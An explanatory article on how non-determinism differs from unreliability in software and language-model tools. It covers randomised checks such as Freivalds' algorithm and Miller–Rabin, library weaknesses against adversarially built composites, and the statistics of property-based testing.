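# Non-determinism in machine-learning and probabilistic software tools, and when it harms reliability

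## What non-determinism is, and how it differs from unreliability

A software tool is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, as a pocket calculator does. It is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs, or take different paths to an output, when run twice on the same input. Chatbots are usually nondeterministic. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word or word fragment. If you ask a chatbot twice for a one-line story, you will probably get two different stories. Programmers also rely on many simpler nondeterministic tools, such as test programs that try random inputs, checks that look at a random sample of the data, and planners that pick at random between equally good routes.

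Reliability is the probability that a tool's output is acceptable under the conditions in which people use it, which is a different property from non-determinism. Engineers have often confused non-determinism with unreliability and treated tools whose output varies as untrustworthy. They are sometimes right to worry, but the reasons have less to do with variation itself than one might expect.

### What counts as input

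The definition of "deterministic" leaves open what counts as input. For example, a program that prints "good morning" before noon and "good afternoon" after it is nondeterministic if we treat it as having no input, because it prints different things on different runs. It is deterministic if we count the clock reading as an input.

Most programs that choose "at random" use a pseudorandom number generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes each new number from the last by a fixed rule. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Seed 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, and seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6, 1. Real generators use better rules and take vastly longer to repeat, but the seed still determines every later number. So a program that draws random numbers is nondeterministic if the seed is left out of the input, and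 deterministic if the seed is included and nothing else changes.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a language model's output in two ways, both true of the same program. The model computes probabilities P for the next piece of text, and a decoding procedure D picks a piece. When the state R of the random number generator is not fixed, the output Y is a draw from a distribution, Y ~ D(P). Once R is fixed, along with the model, its input text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, the output is given by an ordinary function, Y = D(P, R).

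Many inputs can't be fixed with a seed, though. Hydari and Iqbal focus mainly on AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call other software and act on the results. A seed will not stop a web page from changing between two runs, or a remote service from timing out. Even without an agent, some inputs can be hidden from the user. A company's server usually processes many people's requests in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change one person's answer. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the server may well be deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input, while a user who repeats a question still gets different answers.

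*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University slide deck for test engineers, attributes nondeterminism to things testers either cannot control or cannot see. So a claim that a tool is deterministic means little until someone lists the inputs, and it is useful in practice only if users can hold those inputs constant.

### Where the variation comes from

Some programs draw random numbers on purpose. For example, a planning program that reaches a dead end can jump to a random alternative. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reports that random choice had produced plans ten to a hundred times bigger than any produced by complete search. Recording the seed makes such draws repeatable.

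Other variation comes from conditions the programmer does not control, such as how busy the machine is, which of two concurrent tasks the operating system runs first, or which version of a library is installed. The programmer cannot record these conditions as a single number.

Machine learning adds random choices during training. A neural network typically starts with random parameters and processes its training examples in a random order, so two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks. The parameters are fixed after training, so a user who keeps the same network sees none of this variation until they switch to a retrained one.

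Test engineers classify nondeterminism by its source. Menzies and Pecheur call it external when it comes from inputs and events in the environment, and internal when it comes from the system itself, through random draws or the scheduling of simultaneous tasks. A tester can in principle control the external kind. The internal kind is harder to test, because the same test can pass one day and fail the next, and it is hard to tell how many of the possible paths the tests have covered. The usual remedy is to modify the system so that testers can see and control its internal choices, in effect turning them into inputs. The company Antithesis has taken this approach a long way by building a hypervisor (software that runs a whole simulated computer) that turns nondeterministic tests into deterministic ones, as the programmer's blog post *How long must I test* describes.

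### Reliability, and four kinds of tool

Judging whether an output is acceptable requires a specification, and many different outputs may satisfy the same one. For example, any route tied for shortest satisfies "Find a shortest route from A to B", and more sentences than anyone could list satisfy "Write a polite refusal".

A tool's reliability is the sum of q(x) × p(x) over all inputs x. Here q(x) is the proportion of uses in which the input is x, which engineers call the operational profile, and p(x) is the probability that the specification accepts the tool's output for x. For a deterministic tool, p(x) is always 0 or 1, while for a non-deterministic tool it can be any value from 0 to 1.

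Two tools can therefore have the same reliability and behave quite differently. Suppose one is deterministic and handles 95% of inputs correctly, while the other varies and has a 95% chance of being right on every input. If the deterministic tool gets an input wrong, it will get it wrong every time, whereas the other tool will probably get it right on a second try, provided the tries are independent. And if users start to submit more of the inputs the deterministic tool gets wrong, only the deterministic tool's reliability falls.

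Both deterministic and non-deterministic tools can be correct or wrong. A function that returns the length of a list is deterministic and correct. A calendar function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is deterministic and wrong. It gives 1900 a 29th of February every time, so running it again won't expose the mistake. A route planner that picks at random between two equally short routes is non-deterministic and always correct.

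A program can vary and sometimes be wrong when two of its tasks each add one to a shared counter. If the counter stands at 10 and one task finishes before the other starts, the counter reaches 12. If both read the 10 before either writes, both write 11 and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition. One locked up NASA's Remote Agent, an AI program for running a space probe without help from the ground, when it first took control of Deep Space One in 1999. Two of its tasks had hit an unlikely ordering of events that never came up in a year of testing, with about 610 documented tests before launch. Menzies and Pecheur, who describe the failure, report that the program was running again two days later and met all its objectives.

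The blog post *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) raises the same worry about self-driving cars. Some of them use randomness to plan their paths, so a car may pass a test by chance.

### The enemy of reliability

The traditional view concerns cases like Remote Agent. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, stated it in 1995: "Nondeterminism is the enemy of reliability."

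One test of a deterministic program shows what it will always do on that input, but a nondeterministic program may behave differently the next time, so the tester has to run the same input many times. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it stays hidden through 610 runs is 0.999 to the power 610, or about 54%. For a single input, it takes roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

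A 2001 paper at AAAI's AI research symposium *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence*, probably *Average Case Coverage for Validation of AI Systems*, quoted Leveson's sentence and rejected it. The paper concerns programs that search for a proof by building a tree of steps from a goal back to known facts, choosing at random which step to try next. Any single search is unpredictable, but the paper argued that stable patterns emerge across many searches, so that on average random search probes the reachable parts of the search space well enough to establish what the system can do. The software engineer Tim Menzies and various colleagues were making this argument in those years.

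The funnel assumption, which Menzies and Pecheur take from earlier work by Menzies and Singh, is one explanation for why random searches should agree. In many programs, a handful of variables may control nearly everything else, so different random paths keep reaching those same variables and produce similar results. Menzies and Pecheur cite similar ideas from scheduling, fault diagnosis and logic problems. If the assumption holds for a given system, a modest number of random probes will reveal most of what it does.

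An engineer who finds a funnel in one version of a system can't assume that the next version will have one. In *Testing Nondeterminate Systems*, Menzies, Cukic and colleagues (2000) found many stable properties among the possible behaviours of nondeterministic systems, and so thought such systems more testable than their reputation suggested. But they also showed that a seemingly trivial change can make an easily tested system impossibly hard to test.

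The 2001 reply is also only a claim that coverage is adequate on average. That is enough for learning how a system generally behaves, but a safety engineer worries about unusual cases, such as the ordering of events that stopped Remote Agent.

Model checking, which does not rely on sampling, did catch that sort of fault. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a simplified model, including every order in which simultaneous tasks might run. In 1997 a NASA team used one to check parts of Remote Agent and found five concurrency bugs. One was exactly the same kind of bug as the fault that occurred in flight two years later, in a different part of the program. Leveson's sentence is therefore a fair warning about variation that testers can neither control nor enumerate, but it is too broad as a general law, since a route planner that chooses at random harms nobody.

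### A random compiler and a repeatable language model

The old argument has come back with language models. People who expect these models to write most software often compare them to compilers, the programs that translate human-written source code into instructions for a processor. They argue that nobody reads a compiler's output, so nobody should need to read a model's. Sceptics tend to reply that compilers are deterministic and language models are not.

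In the essay *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Isaac Van Doren thinks the sceptics are right to reject the comparison but wrong about why. A compiler must choose which of the processor's registers, its small fast storage slots, will hold each value. The essay imagines one that chooses at random. Each compilation would produce a different file, but every file would still do what the source code specifies, so the compiler would be nondeterministic but no less useful.

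A language model can be made repeatable. Van Doren sent a small model the same request for a one-sentence story about a broken robot under three settings: a temperature of zero, some randomness with a fixed seed, and some randomness with no seed. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Over two runs, the first two settings gave the same story and the third did not. However, a programmer who used the repeatable version to write code would still encounter all the familiar mistakes.

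On this account, the two tools differ because prompts lack the semantics that programming languages have. Java has an 892-page specification of what each construct does. If a correct program misbehaves, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. An English request to a language model has no such specification, so when the result is disappointing, nobody can point to something that is broken.

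This is sound as an argument about correctness. Under the definition of reliability, whether an output is acceptable depends on the specification and that output, not on whether the next run would produce it again.

Determinism still matters for debugging, so Van Doren goes too far in calling it "completely irrelevant". Suppose a programmer using the random compiler writes a C program and forgets to give a variable a starting value. The program uses whatever value an earlier step left in that variable's register. Because the compiler chooses registers at random, one build can crash and the next run perfectly. The compiler is still correct, because the C language doesn't define how such a program should behave. But when the programmer adds a line to investigate the crash and recompiles, the crash may disappear, which makes the bug harder to find.

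In *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, Groce and Holmes call predictability a critically important and surprisingly neglected part of reliability. Unwanted nondeterminism produces flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code. It also disrupts test reduction, in which a developer removes pieces from a failing input one at a time, reruns the program, and keeps each removal that still leaves the failure in place. If the failure appears in only half the runs, the developer can't tell from one passing run whether the removed piece was needed to trigger it.

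Non-determinism can also make audits harder. Auditors can check whether anyone has tampered with a program by recompiling its published source and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the distributed file. A randomising compiler would make this comparison fail even if every file it produced were correct. Publishing the seed along with the file easily solves the problem. Debuggers and auditors therefore need to be able to repeat a particular run on request, and a tool can allow this while still varying freely the rest of the time.

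Van Doren partly concedes the point, noting that real compilers often are not quite deterministic and that this is fine for "almost everyone". The exceptions are mostly people who have to debug or audit.

### Three grades of sameness

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "the same output". The strictest is bitwise reproducibility, in which every run gives output identical to the last bit. For a language model, this requires decoding without random draws, arithmetic in a fixed order, and unchanged hardware and software. The researchers value it for debugging, audits and regression testing, in which developers check that a change to a program has not broken what used to work.

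Distributional reproducibility requires only that the frequencies of a tool's answers stay the same. A tool that answers "yes" to a question in about 700 of 1,000 runs this month and about 700 of 1,000 next month has this property, though nobody can predict its next answer. Semantic stability requires that the meaning or practical outcome stay the same even if the wording changes, as when a tool answers "the total is 42" one time and "it comes to 42" the next.

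Joshi and colleagues rank semantic stability as the weakest of the three, but a tool can be distributionally reproducible without it. The tool that says "yes" 70% of the time has steady frequencies but often contradicts itself. A tool whose favourite phrasing shifts after an update while its answers stay the same is semantically stable but not distributionally reproducible. The random compiler is semantically stable without being bitwise reproducible, since its files differ but the programs behave alike, at least when the source code has no mistakes like the one above. None of the three grades measures correctness, so the faulty calendar function passes them all.

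### Four questions about a guarantee

If producing the same output each time does not make a tool dependable, a guarantee might, and guarantees can cover tools whose output varies. Whether to rely on a guarantee depends on which error it bounds, how tightly, over which source of randomness, and under what assumptions.

A checker might compare two large files, each of 1,000 blocks, by reading 100 positions chosen at random. Any mismatch proves that the files differ, so the checker's only possible error is to miss a difference, and its guarantee bounds the chance of that error. If at least 5% of the blocks differ, each reading has at most a 95% chance of landing on a matching pair. The chance that all 100 readings match, and the checker misses the difference, is then at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

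The randomness here comes from the checker, so the 0.6% holds for any two files that differ that much, wherever the differences lie. A deterministic checker that always reads the first 100 blocks has much the same figure only if we assume that the differences fall in random places, and then the randomness comes from the files. If the damage is all at the far end of the disk, this checker will miss it on every run.

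The random checker also relies on two assumptions. First, its draws must be unpredictable, because someone who knows the seed could avoid detection by altering only blocks it will skip. Second, files that differ must do so in at least 5% of their blocks. If they differ in only one block, the checker will miss the difference about 90% of the time.

The same considerations apply to a language model that has answered 95% of a test's questions correctly. Here, an error is a wrong answer to a question like those on the test. The more questions the test has, the more precisely the score estimates the error rate. The score depends on chance in how the testers picked the questions and, if the model samples its words, in that sampling too. It applies to users only if we assume they ask similar questions. Setting the model's temperature to zero does not guarantee any limit on its errors.

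## Randomised checks whose chance of error can be calculated

The checker that compares two files at 100 random positions is a randomised algorithm, a procedure that makes random choices on purpose. Such choices can either lengthen the running time or make the answer wrong, and designers can often calculate the risk.

A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but its running time varies, whereas a Monte Carlo algorithm runs for a limited time but may give a wrong answer. Suppose a program has to find the letter a in a long list that is half a's and half b's. The Las Vegas version checks random positions until it finds an a, which takes two checks on average but could take 20. The Monte Carlo version stops after ten checks, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding only b's.

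Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, picks one item as a pivot, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each group in the same way. It becomes a Las Vegas algorithm if it picks each pivot at random. If it always picks the first item, a list of a million items that is already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons, because each split removes only one item. With random pivots, the average is about 25 million, whatever order the items start in.

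A user can turn a Las Vegas algorithm into a Monte Carlo one by stopping it early. If the cutoff is ten times the average running time, at most one run in ten will be cut off, because if more runs lasted that long, they alone would push the average above its actual value. Turning a Monte Carlo algorithm into a Las Vegas one requires a quick way to verify answers, so that the program can repeat the algorithm until an answer passes.

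### One-sided error and repetition

The file checker has one-sided error because only its "no difference found" answer can be wrong. A program that reads 100 random ballots from a large pile and reports which side is ahead has two-sided error because either answer can be wrong.

Repeating a check, which computer scientists call amplification, reduces both kinds of error, but it reduces one-sided error much faster. Suppose each run has a 1 in 3 chance of error. With one-sided error, a single mismatch is conclusive, so 11 runs give the wrong answer only if all 11 miss it, which has a chance of (1/3)^11, or 1 in 177,147. With two-sided error, we have to take a majority vote, and the majority of 11 runs is still wrong about 12% of the time. More runs can make that chance as small as we like, provided each run is right more than half the time.

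These calculations assume that the draws are independent. Ten runs from the same seed give no more evidence than one run, and ten answers from a language model may all share the same mistake.

### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check with one-sided error that is simple enough to prove in a few lines. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get each entry of the product AB, we take a row of A and a column of B, multiply their entries in pairs, and add up the results. Suppose someone gives us three n × n matrices and claims that AB = C. We could check by computing AB ourselves, but Freivalds found a cheaper way:

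1. Toss a coin n times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, reject the claim. Otherwise, accept it for this round.

Multiplying by B and then by A has the same effect as multiplying by AB. A correct C therefore always passes, so any C that fails is wrong.

Take A = [[2,3],[3,4]], B = [[1,0],[1,2]] and C = [[6,5],[8,7]], writing each matrix row by row. The true product AB is [[5,6],[7,8]], so C has its columns swapped. If the coin tosses give r = (1,1), then Br = (1,3) and A(Br) = (11,15). Cr is also (11,15), so this round misses the error. If the tosses give r = (1,0), then Br = (1,1) and A(Br) = (5,7), but Cr = (6,8), which exposes the error. The vector (0,1) also exposes it and (0,0) misses it, so each round has a 1 in 2 chance of catching this error.

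For any wrong C, a round misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d, in row i and column j. The round misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry equals d × r_j plus a sum S that depends only on the other coin tosses. Making those tosses first fixes S. The last toss then makes the entry either S or S + d. These differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the chance of a miss is at most 1/2. Ten independent rounds all miss with probability at most (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024.

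For n = 1,000, the schoolbook method of computing AB takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds' check takes at most three million, and ten rounds take at most 30 million. For large matrices, no multiplication method can remove this advantage. The number of operations needed by the best possible method grows roughly as n to the power ω, and many computer scientists expected ω to be 2, which would have made recomputing a product almost as fast as checking it. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The proof doesn't rule out a fast deterministic check that avoids recomputing the product.

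As with the file checker, the bound holds for every input because the randomness comes from the tool, but only if the coin tosses are unpredictable. Suppose a tool always used the same ten vectors on 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. A forger who knew them could find a nonzero row of 1,000 numbers that gives zero when multiplied by each vector, because these ten equations in 1,000 unknowns always have such a solution. Adding this row to any row of the true product gives a wrong matrix that passes all ten rounds every time.

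The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. If the program rounds its numbers, the two columns may differ slightly even when C is right. The check therefore has to allow small differences, and a rejection no longer proves that C is wrong.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Such numbers have too many possible factors to try them all, so programs test for properties that every prime has.

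One such property is Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. To test a number n, a program picks a base a and computes the remainder of a^(n−1) when divided by n. Any remainder other than 1 proves that n is composite, meaning it has smaller factors. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

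The Miller–Rabin test avoids this problem by checking how the powers reach 1. The program writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd. It computes the remainder of a^d when divided by n, then squares it e − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1, because only 1 and n − 1 leave remainder 1 when squared.

To test 561, write 560 as 2^4 × 35. Dividing 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280 by 561 leaves remainders 263, 166, 67 and 1, so the square of 67 leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. This proves that 561 is composite without finding any of its factors.

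Some composite numbers pass the test with some bases. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. However, any odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the program draws t bases at random, the chance that the number passes with all of them is therefore at most (1/4)^t. For 40 bases, this bound is 2^−80, or about 1 in 10^24. As with Freivalds' check, the bound covers every input, including a number designed by an attacker, because the program draws its bases after the attacker has chosen the number.

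### The chance that a number which passed is composite

A composite number has at most a 1 in 4^10, or about 1 in a million, chance of passing ten rounds. This is not the chance that a number which passes is composite, which also depends on where the numbers come from.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is prime and every composite has the worst possible 1/4 chance of passing a round. The prime and about 250 composites pass the first round, so a number that passes has a 99.6% chance of being composite. After ten rounds that chance is about 0.1%, still a thousand times higher than the 1 in a million chance that a given composite passes all ten. If an attacker supplies all the numbers and sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

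In ordinary use the error is far smaller than the bound suggests, because most composites pass the test for very few bases. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) quotes a formula that Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance proved in 1993 for odd numbers chosen at random. It implies that a random 1,024-bit odd number that passes three rounds is composite with probability below 2^−89. For a 1,024-bit composite chosen by someone else, three rounds guarantee only that the test will miss it at most 1 time in 64.

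### Composites built to pass

Albrecht and colleagues studied what happens when programmers confuse these two situations. They examined the primality tests in 14 software libraries and tried to build composite numbers that would pass each one.

The most serious failures came from predictable bases. In 1995, François Arnault published a method for constructing a composite that passes the test with every base on a given list, by choosing prime factors whose remainders meet certain conditions. JSBN, a JavaScript library, drew its bases at random, but only from the 168 primes below 1,000. The researchers built a 4,279-bit composite that passes with all 168, so extra rounds do not detect it.

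GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, drew bases from the full range, but its random number generator started from the same state on every call, so the same number always got the same bases. An attacker could therefore test composites privately until one passed, and that number would pass for everyone else too. The researchers found such a composite for 15 rounds, the lowest number that GMP's documentation called reasonable. The search used 872 processor cores for the equivalent of about 39 hours. With fresh random bases, the composite would have at most a 1 in a billion chance of passing 15 rounds, but in GMP it passed every time.

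OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, chose its bases properly but used too few. By default it ran two rounds for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. That is enough for random candidates, but an attacker can choose an odd x for which 2x + 1 and 4x + 1 are both prime and multiply the two. For example, x = 9 gives 19 × 37 = 703, and 162 of the 702 possible bases fail to show that 703 is composite. For large numbers of this form, the share of such bases is almost exactly a quarter, so these numbers passed OpenSSL's two rounds 1 time in 16, although the documentation advertised a failure rate below 2^−80.

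The table gives the main failures and what the developers had done by the time the paper came out.

| Library | Weakness | How often a built composite passed | Response by late 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Two rounds for large numbers | 1 in 16 | Default still weak against attackers |
| GMP | Same generator state on every call | Always, up to 15 rounds | None |
| Mini-GMP | Bases from a fixed formula | Always, up to 101 rounds | None |
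| JSBN | Bases from a short list | Always | No reply |
| Cryptlib | First primes, in order | Always | No change; a code comment already noted limits |
| LibTomMath, LibTomCrypt | First primes, in order | Always | Planned to switch to Baillie–PSW |
| WolfSSL | Code taken from LibTomMath | Always | Pseudorandom bases, more rounds |
| Go before version 1.8 | Generator seeded with the tested number | Always, up to 13 rounds | Had already added a second test in 2017 |
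| Bouncy Castle (C#) | One round when checking key-exchange settings | 1 in 4 | Replaced the check with a list of approved settings |
| Botan | Six rounds in the weaker of two checks | 1 in 4,096 | More rounds and a second test |

Such failures can expose private messages. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection, using numbers that may come from a server or a published standard. If one of those numbers is secretly a product of small enough primes, an eavesdropper can work out the key. Even a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing the check may be enough, because a malicious server can keep sending new numbers until the other computer accepts one. OpenSSL was not vulnerable to this attack because it also required a special relationship between the primes, which the researchers' composites could not satisfy.

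In 2016 the developers of socat, a networking tool, announced that a 1,024-bit number built into the program, which was supposed to be prime, was not. They did not know how it had been chosen, and could not rule out a deliberate back door.

Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a different check called a Lucas test. Baillie–PSW is deterministic and has no proven error bound for large numbers. No composite below 2^64 passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does, but the number theorist Carl Pomerance has argued that infinitely many probably exist. Miller–Rabin with enough unpredictable bases therefore has the stronger guarantee, while Baillie–PSW is harder to misuse because it doesn't require choosing random bases or a number of rounds. A library can also run both, as Crypto++ did, and the researchers found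 no composite that Crypto++ would accept as prime.

The developer of another library, Catacomb, switched to Baillie–PSW because of the paper, although the library already used 32 rounds with random bases. The new test was also somewhat faster. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson avoided the confusion over rounds with a test that takes only the number to be checked. Its guarantee covers all inputs.

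Brilliant's *prime testing* also notes that fixed bases are safe for small enough numbers. The smallest composite that passes with both base 2 and base 3 is 1,373,653, so those two bases always give the right answer below that number.

### What randomness buys

Programmers could test large numbers for primality without randomness, using Gary Miller's original test from the 1970s. To test a number n, its later, sharper form tries every base up to 2(ln n)^2, where ln is the natural logarithm, and it is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 using Anthropic's models, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so Miller's test no longer rests on an unproved assumption.

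However, for a 2,048-bit number the limit is about four million bases. If each one takes a millisecond, the deterministic test takes over an hour. Testing forty random bases takes 0.04 seconds and leaves a chance of error of at most 2^−80, so almost everyone would choose the random test.

Theorists ask more generally whether randomness ever lets a program solve a problem that it could not otherwise solve with similar resources. When the resource is time, the question is whether P = BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic programs can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that may draw random numbers and be wrong up to a third of the time.

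L and BPL are the corresponding classes for programs whose memory is proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a billion items, that is enough for a few counters of about 30 bits each. A typical BPL problem is to estimate where a random walk through a network will end. A randomised program can simulate many walks while storing little more than the current position. Until 2026, the best general method of removing the randomness needed memory that grew almost as fast as the logarithm raised to the power 3/2.

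In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness does not let programs with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), calls this one of the great derandomisation conjectures short of P = BPP, though hardly anyone had doubted it. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI soon added a version for the proof checker Lean.

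Other tasks no longer need randomness either. In June 2026, five researchers found a fast deterministic method, using many processors at once, for pairing up two groups of people given who is willing to be paired with whom. This had been an open problem since the 1980s, according to Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026). In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic method that finds the cheapest way to connect a network and takes time proportional to the network's size. Only a randomised method had been that fast before, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

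None of this makes randomised checks obsolete. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, and L = BPL is a theorem about memory, so the deterministic program may be slower. For example, programmers knew long before 2026 that a deterministic program can check a matrix product C with very little memory by recomputing one entry at a time. But for n = 1,000 this takes a billion multiplications, compared with 30 million for ten rounds of Freivalds' check.

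Randomness also has some advantages that no such theorem can remove, because they come from not having to read or send all the data. In the list that is half a's and half b's, a deterministic program may have to look at every b before it finds an a, while a program that checks random positions needs two tries on average.

Suppose two people in different cities each have a one-gigabyte file and want to know whether the files are identical. Any deterministic method that works for every pair of files must sometimes send eight billion bits, the full length of a file. A randomised method needs to send only 128. One person treats their file as a single huge number, divides it by a random 64-bit prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. The other person divides their own file by the same prime and compares the remainders. If the remainders differ, the files differ. If the files differ, the chance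 that the remainders still match is less than one in a billion, because only a tiny fraction of 64-bit primes can divide the difference between the two numbers.

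## Random testing and statistical checking of program properties

Each round of Freivalds' check is proven to catch any wrong matrix product at least half the time. Most software has no such proof, but programmers can still run it on random inputs and look for outputs that break a rule. This finds many faults, but the result is harder to interpret when it finds none.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary unit test checks a program on an input the programmer picked. For example, it might check that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool looks for an input that breaks it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Python programmers mostly use a similar tool called Hypothesis.

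Suppose a programmer has written a run-length encoder, which replaces repeated letters with a count, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b". A decoder turns the result back into the original text, but it has a fault: it assumes that every count is a single digit. A property-based test would go like this:

1. The programmer states the property that decoding an encoded text gives back the original.
2. The programmer chooses a generator, a small program that produces random inputs. Here it produces texts of up to 20 letters.
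3. The tool generates an input, runs the encoder and decoder on it, and checks the property. It repeats this many times, often 100 by default.
4. If an input breaks the property, the tool shrinks it to a simpler one that still fails. A text with twelve z's in a row might shrink to "aaaaaaaaaa", since no text with fewer than ten letters can fail.
5. The tool stores the shrunken input and tries it first next time, so the programmer can see whether a repair has worked. Storing the input is safer than storing the seed, because the same seed will produce different inputs if someone changes the generator.

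Like Freivalds' check, this test has one-sided error. The failing input of ten a's proves that the program breaks the stated property, and anyone can run the program on it again. If no tested input fails, the property may hold for every input, or the test may have missed an input that breaks it.

### What a clean run is worth

Let p be the probability that a randomly generated input breaks the property. If the inputs are drawn independently, the chance that n inputs all miss the fault is (1 − p)^n. A test with 100 inputs therefore has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs.

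The programmer doesn't know the failure rate p, only that n inputs have passed. The largest p that gives n passes at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, or about 3. After n clean runs, the programmer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This bound is 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Supporting a claim that fewer than one input in a million fails takes about three million clean runs.

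The 95% means that, whatever the value of p, a programmer who follows the rule has at most a 5% chance of stating a limit that is too low. It is not the probability that the limit stated for this particular program is correct.

Unlike in Freivalds' check, p has no guaranteed minimum for an ordinary program, and may be as low as one in a trillion for some faults. Runs without failures therefore support an upper bound on how often the program fails on such inputs, but can't show that it has no faults.

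Longer testing also brings diminishing returns. If each random input triggers fault i with probability pᵢ, then n independent inputs will find Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n] faults on average. The common faults turn up early, leaving the rare ones. The post *How long must I test* on emptysqua.re describes a 2020 study of fuzzers, tools that feed programs vast numbers of inputs in search of crashes. Across hundreds of programs, the number of inputs needed to find each further bug rose exponentially.

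### How the generator sets p

The value of p depends on the generator as well as the program. If the generator for the run-length test picks evenly from all 26 letters, a text of 20 letters contains a run of ten or more about 1 time in 500 billion, so the test would practically never find the fault. If it picks only a's and b's, the chance is about 1 in 85, and the test would probably find the fault within 100 tries.

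The 3/n rule is correct for both generators, but it bounds the failure rate only on the inputs each one produces. The bound carries over to real use only if the generator produces inputs in roughly the same proportions as users do. People use run-length encoding mostly for data with long runs, such as scanned pages, so a thousand passing tests on evenly mixed letters would be little evidence that the program works on such data.

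Many properties apply only to valid inputs, which random generation may rarely produce. Binary search, for example, works only on sorted lists, and a random list of ten different numbers has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of being sorted. The simplest approach is to generate arbitrary inputs and skip the invalid ones, but a test of binary search might then skip every list longer than a few items and still report success. Most tools show how many inputs they skipped, but Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Etna* that the Rust and Racket versions do not.

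Keles and colleagues compare random test generators by planting known faults in programs. Because a random generator's results vary between runs, they usually run each generator ten times per fault and count the fault as found only if all ten runs find it within a minute. Skipping invalid inputs works well for simple search trees and less well for trees with stricter rules. They call it hopeless for testing compilers, which need C programs with well-defined behaviour. The alternative is to write a generator that builds only valid inputs, but this can be so hard that a good one may count as a research result.

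Even a generator that can produce every valid input can almost never produce the ones that expose a bug. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole-number generator that in effect tosses a coin, returning 0 on heads and calling itself and adding 1 to the result on tails. It therefore returns 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and n with probability 2^−(n+1). The chance of a number above 30 is 2^−31, or about 1 in two billion. A program that fails only on numbers above 30 therefore has a 99.95% chance of passing a million tests. Palamedes, a recent tool that writes generators automatically, produces a generator like this one.

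A programmer could instead draw numbers evenly from 0 to 1,000. A fault above 30 would then almost certainly show up on the first or second try, but 100 tests would have a 90% chance of never trying 0, a common source of bugs. A mixture of the two generators would catch both kinds of fault.

### Proofs about generators

Earlier tools could prove that a generator is sound, meaning that it produces only valid inputs, and complete, meaning that it can produce all of them. The coin-tossing generator is both, because 2^−(n+1) is never zero. Ng and colleagues built Basalt, a library for the proof checker Lean, to prove properties of the probabilities as well.

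Basalt uses the same generator code for testing and proofs. In testing, the code runs with pseudorandom numbers. For proofs, Lean treats it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible output. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the chance that the generator never finishes. Ng and colleagues proved, for example, that the coin-tossing generator's average output is at most 1, which makes the skew obvious.

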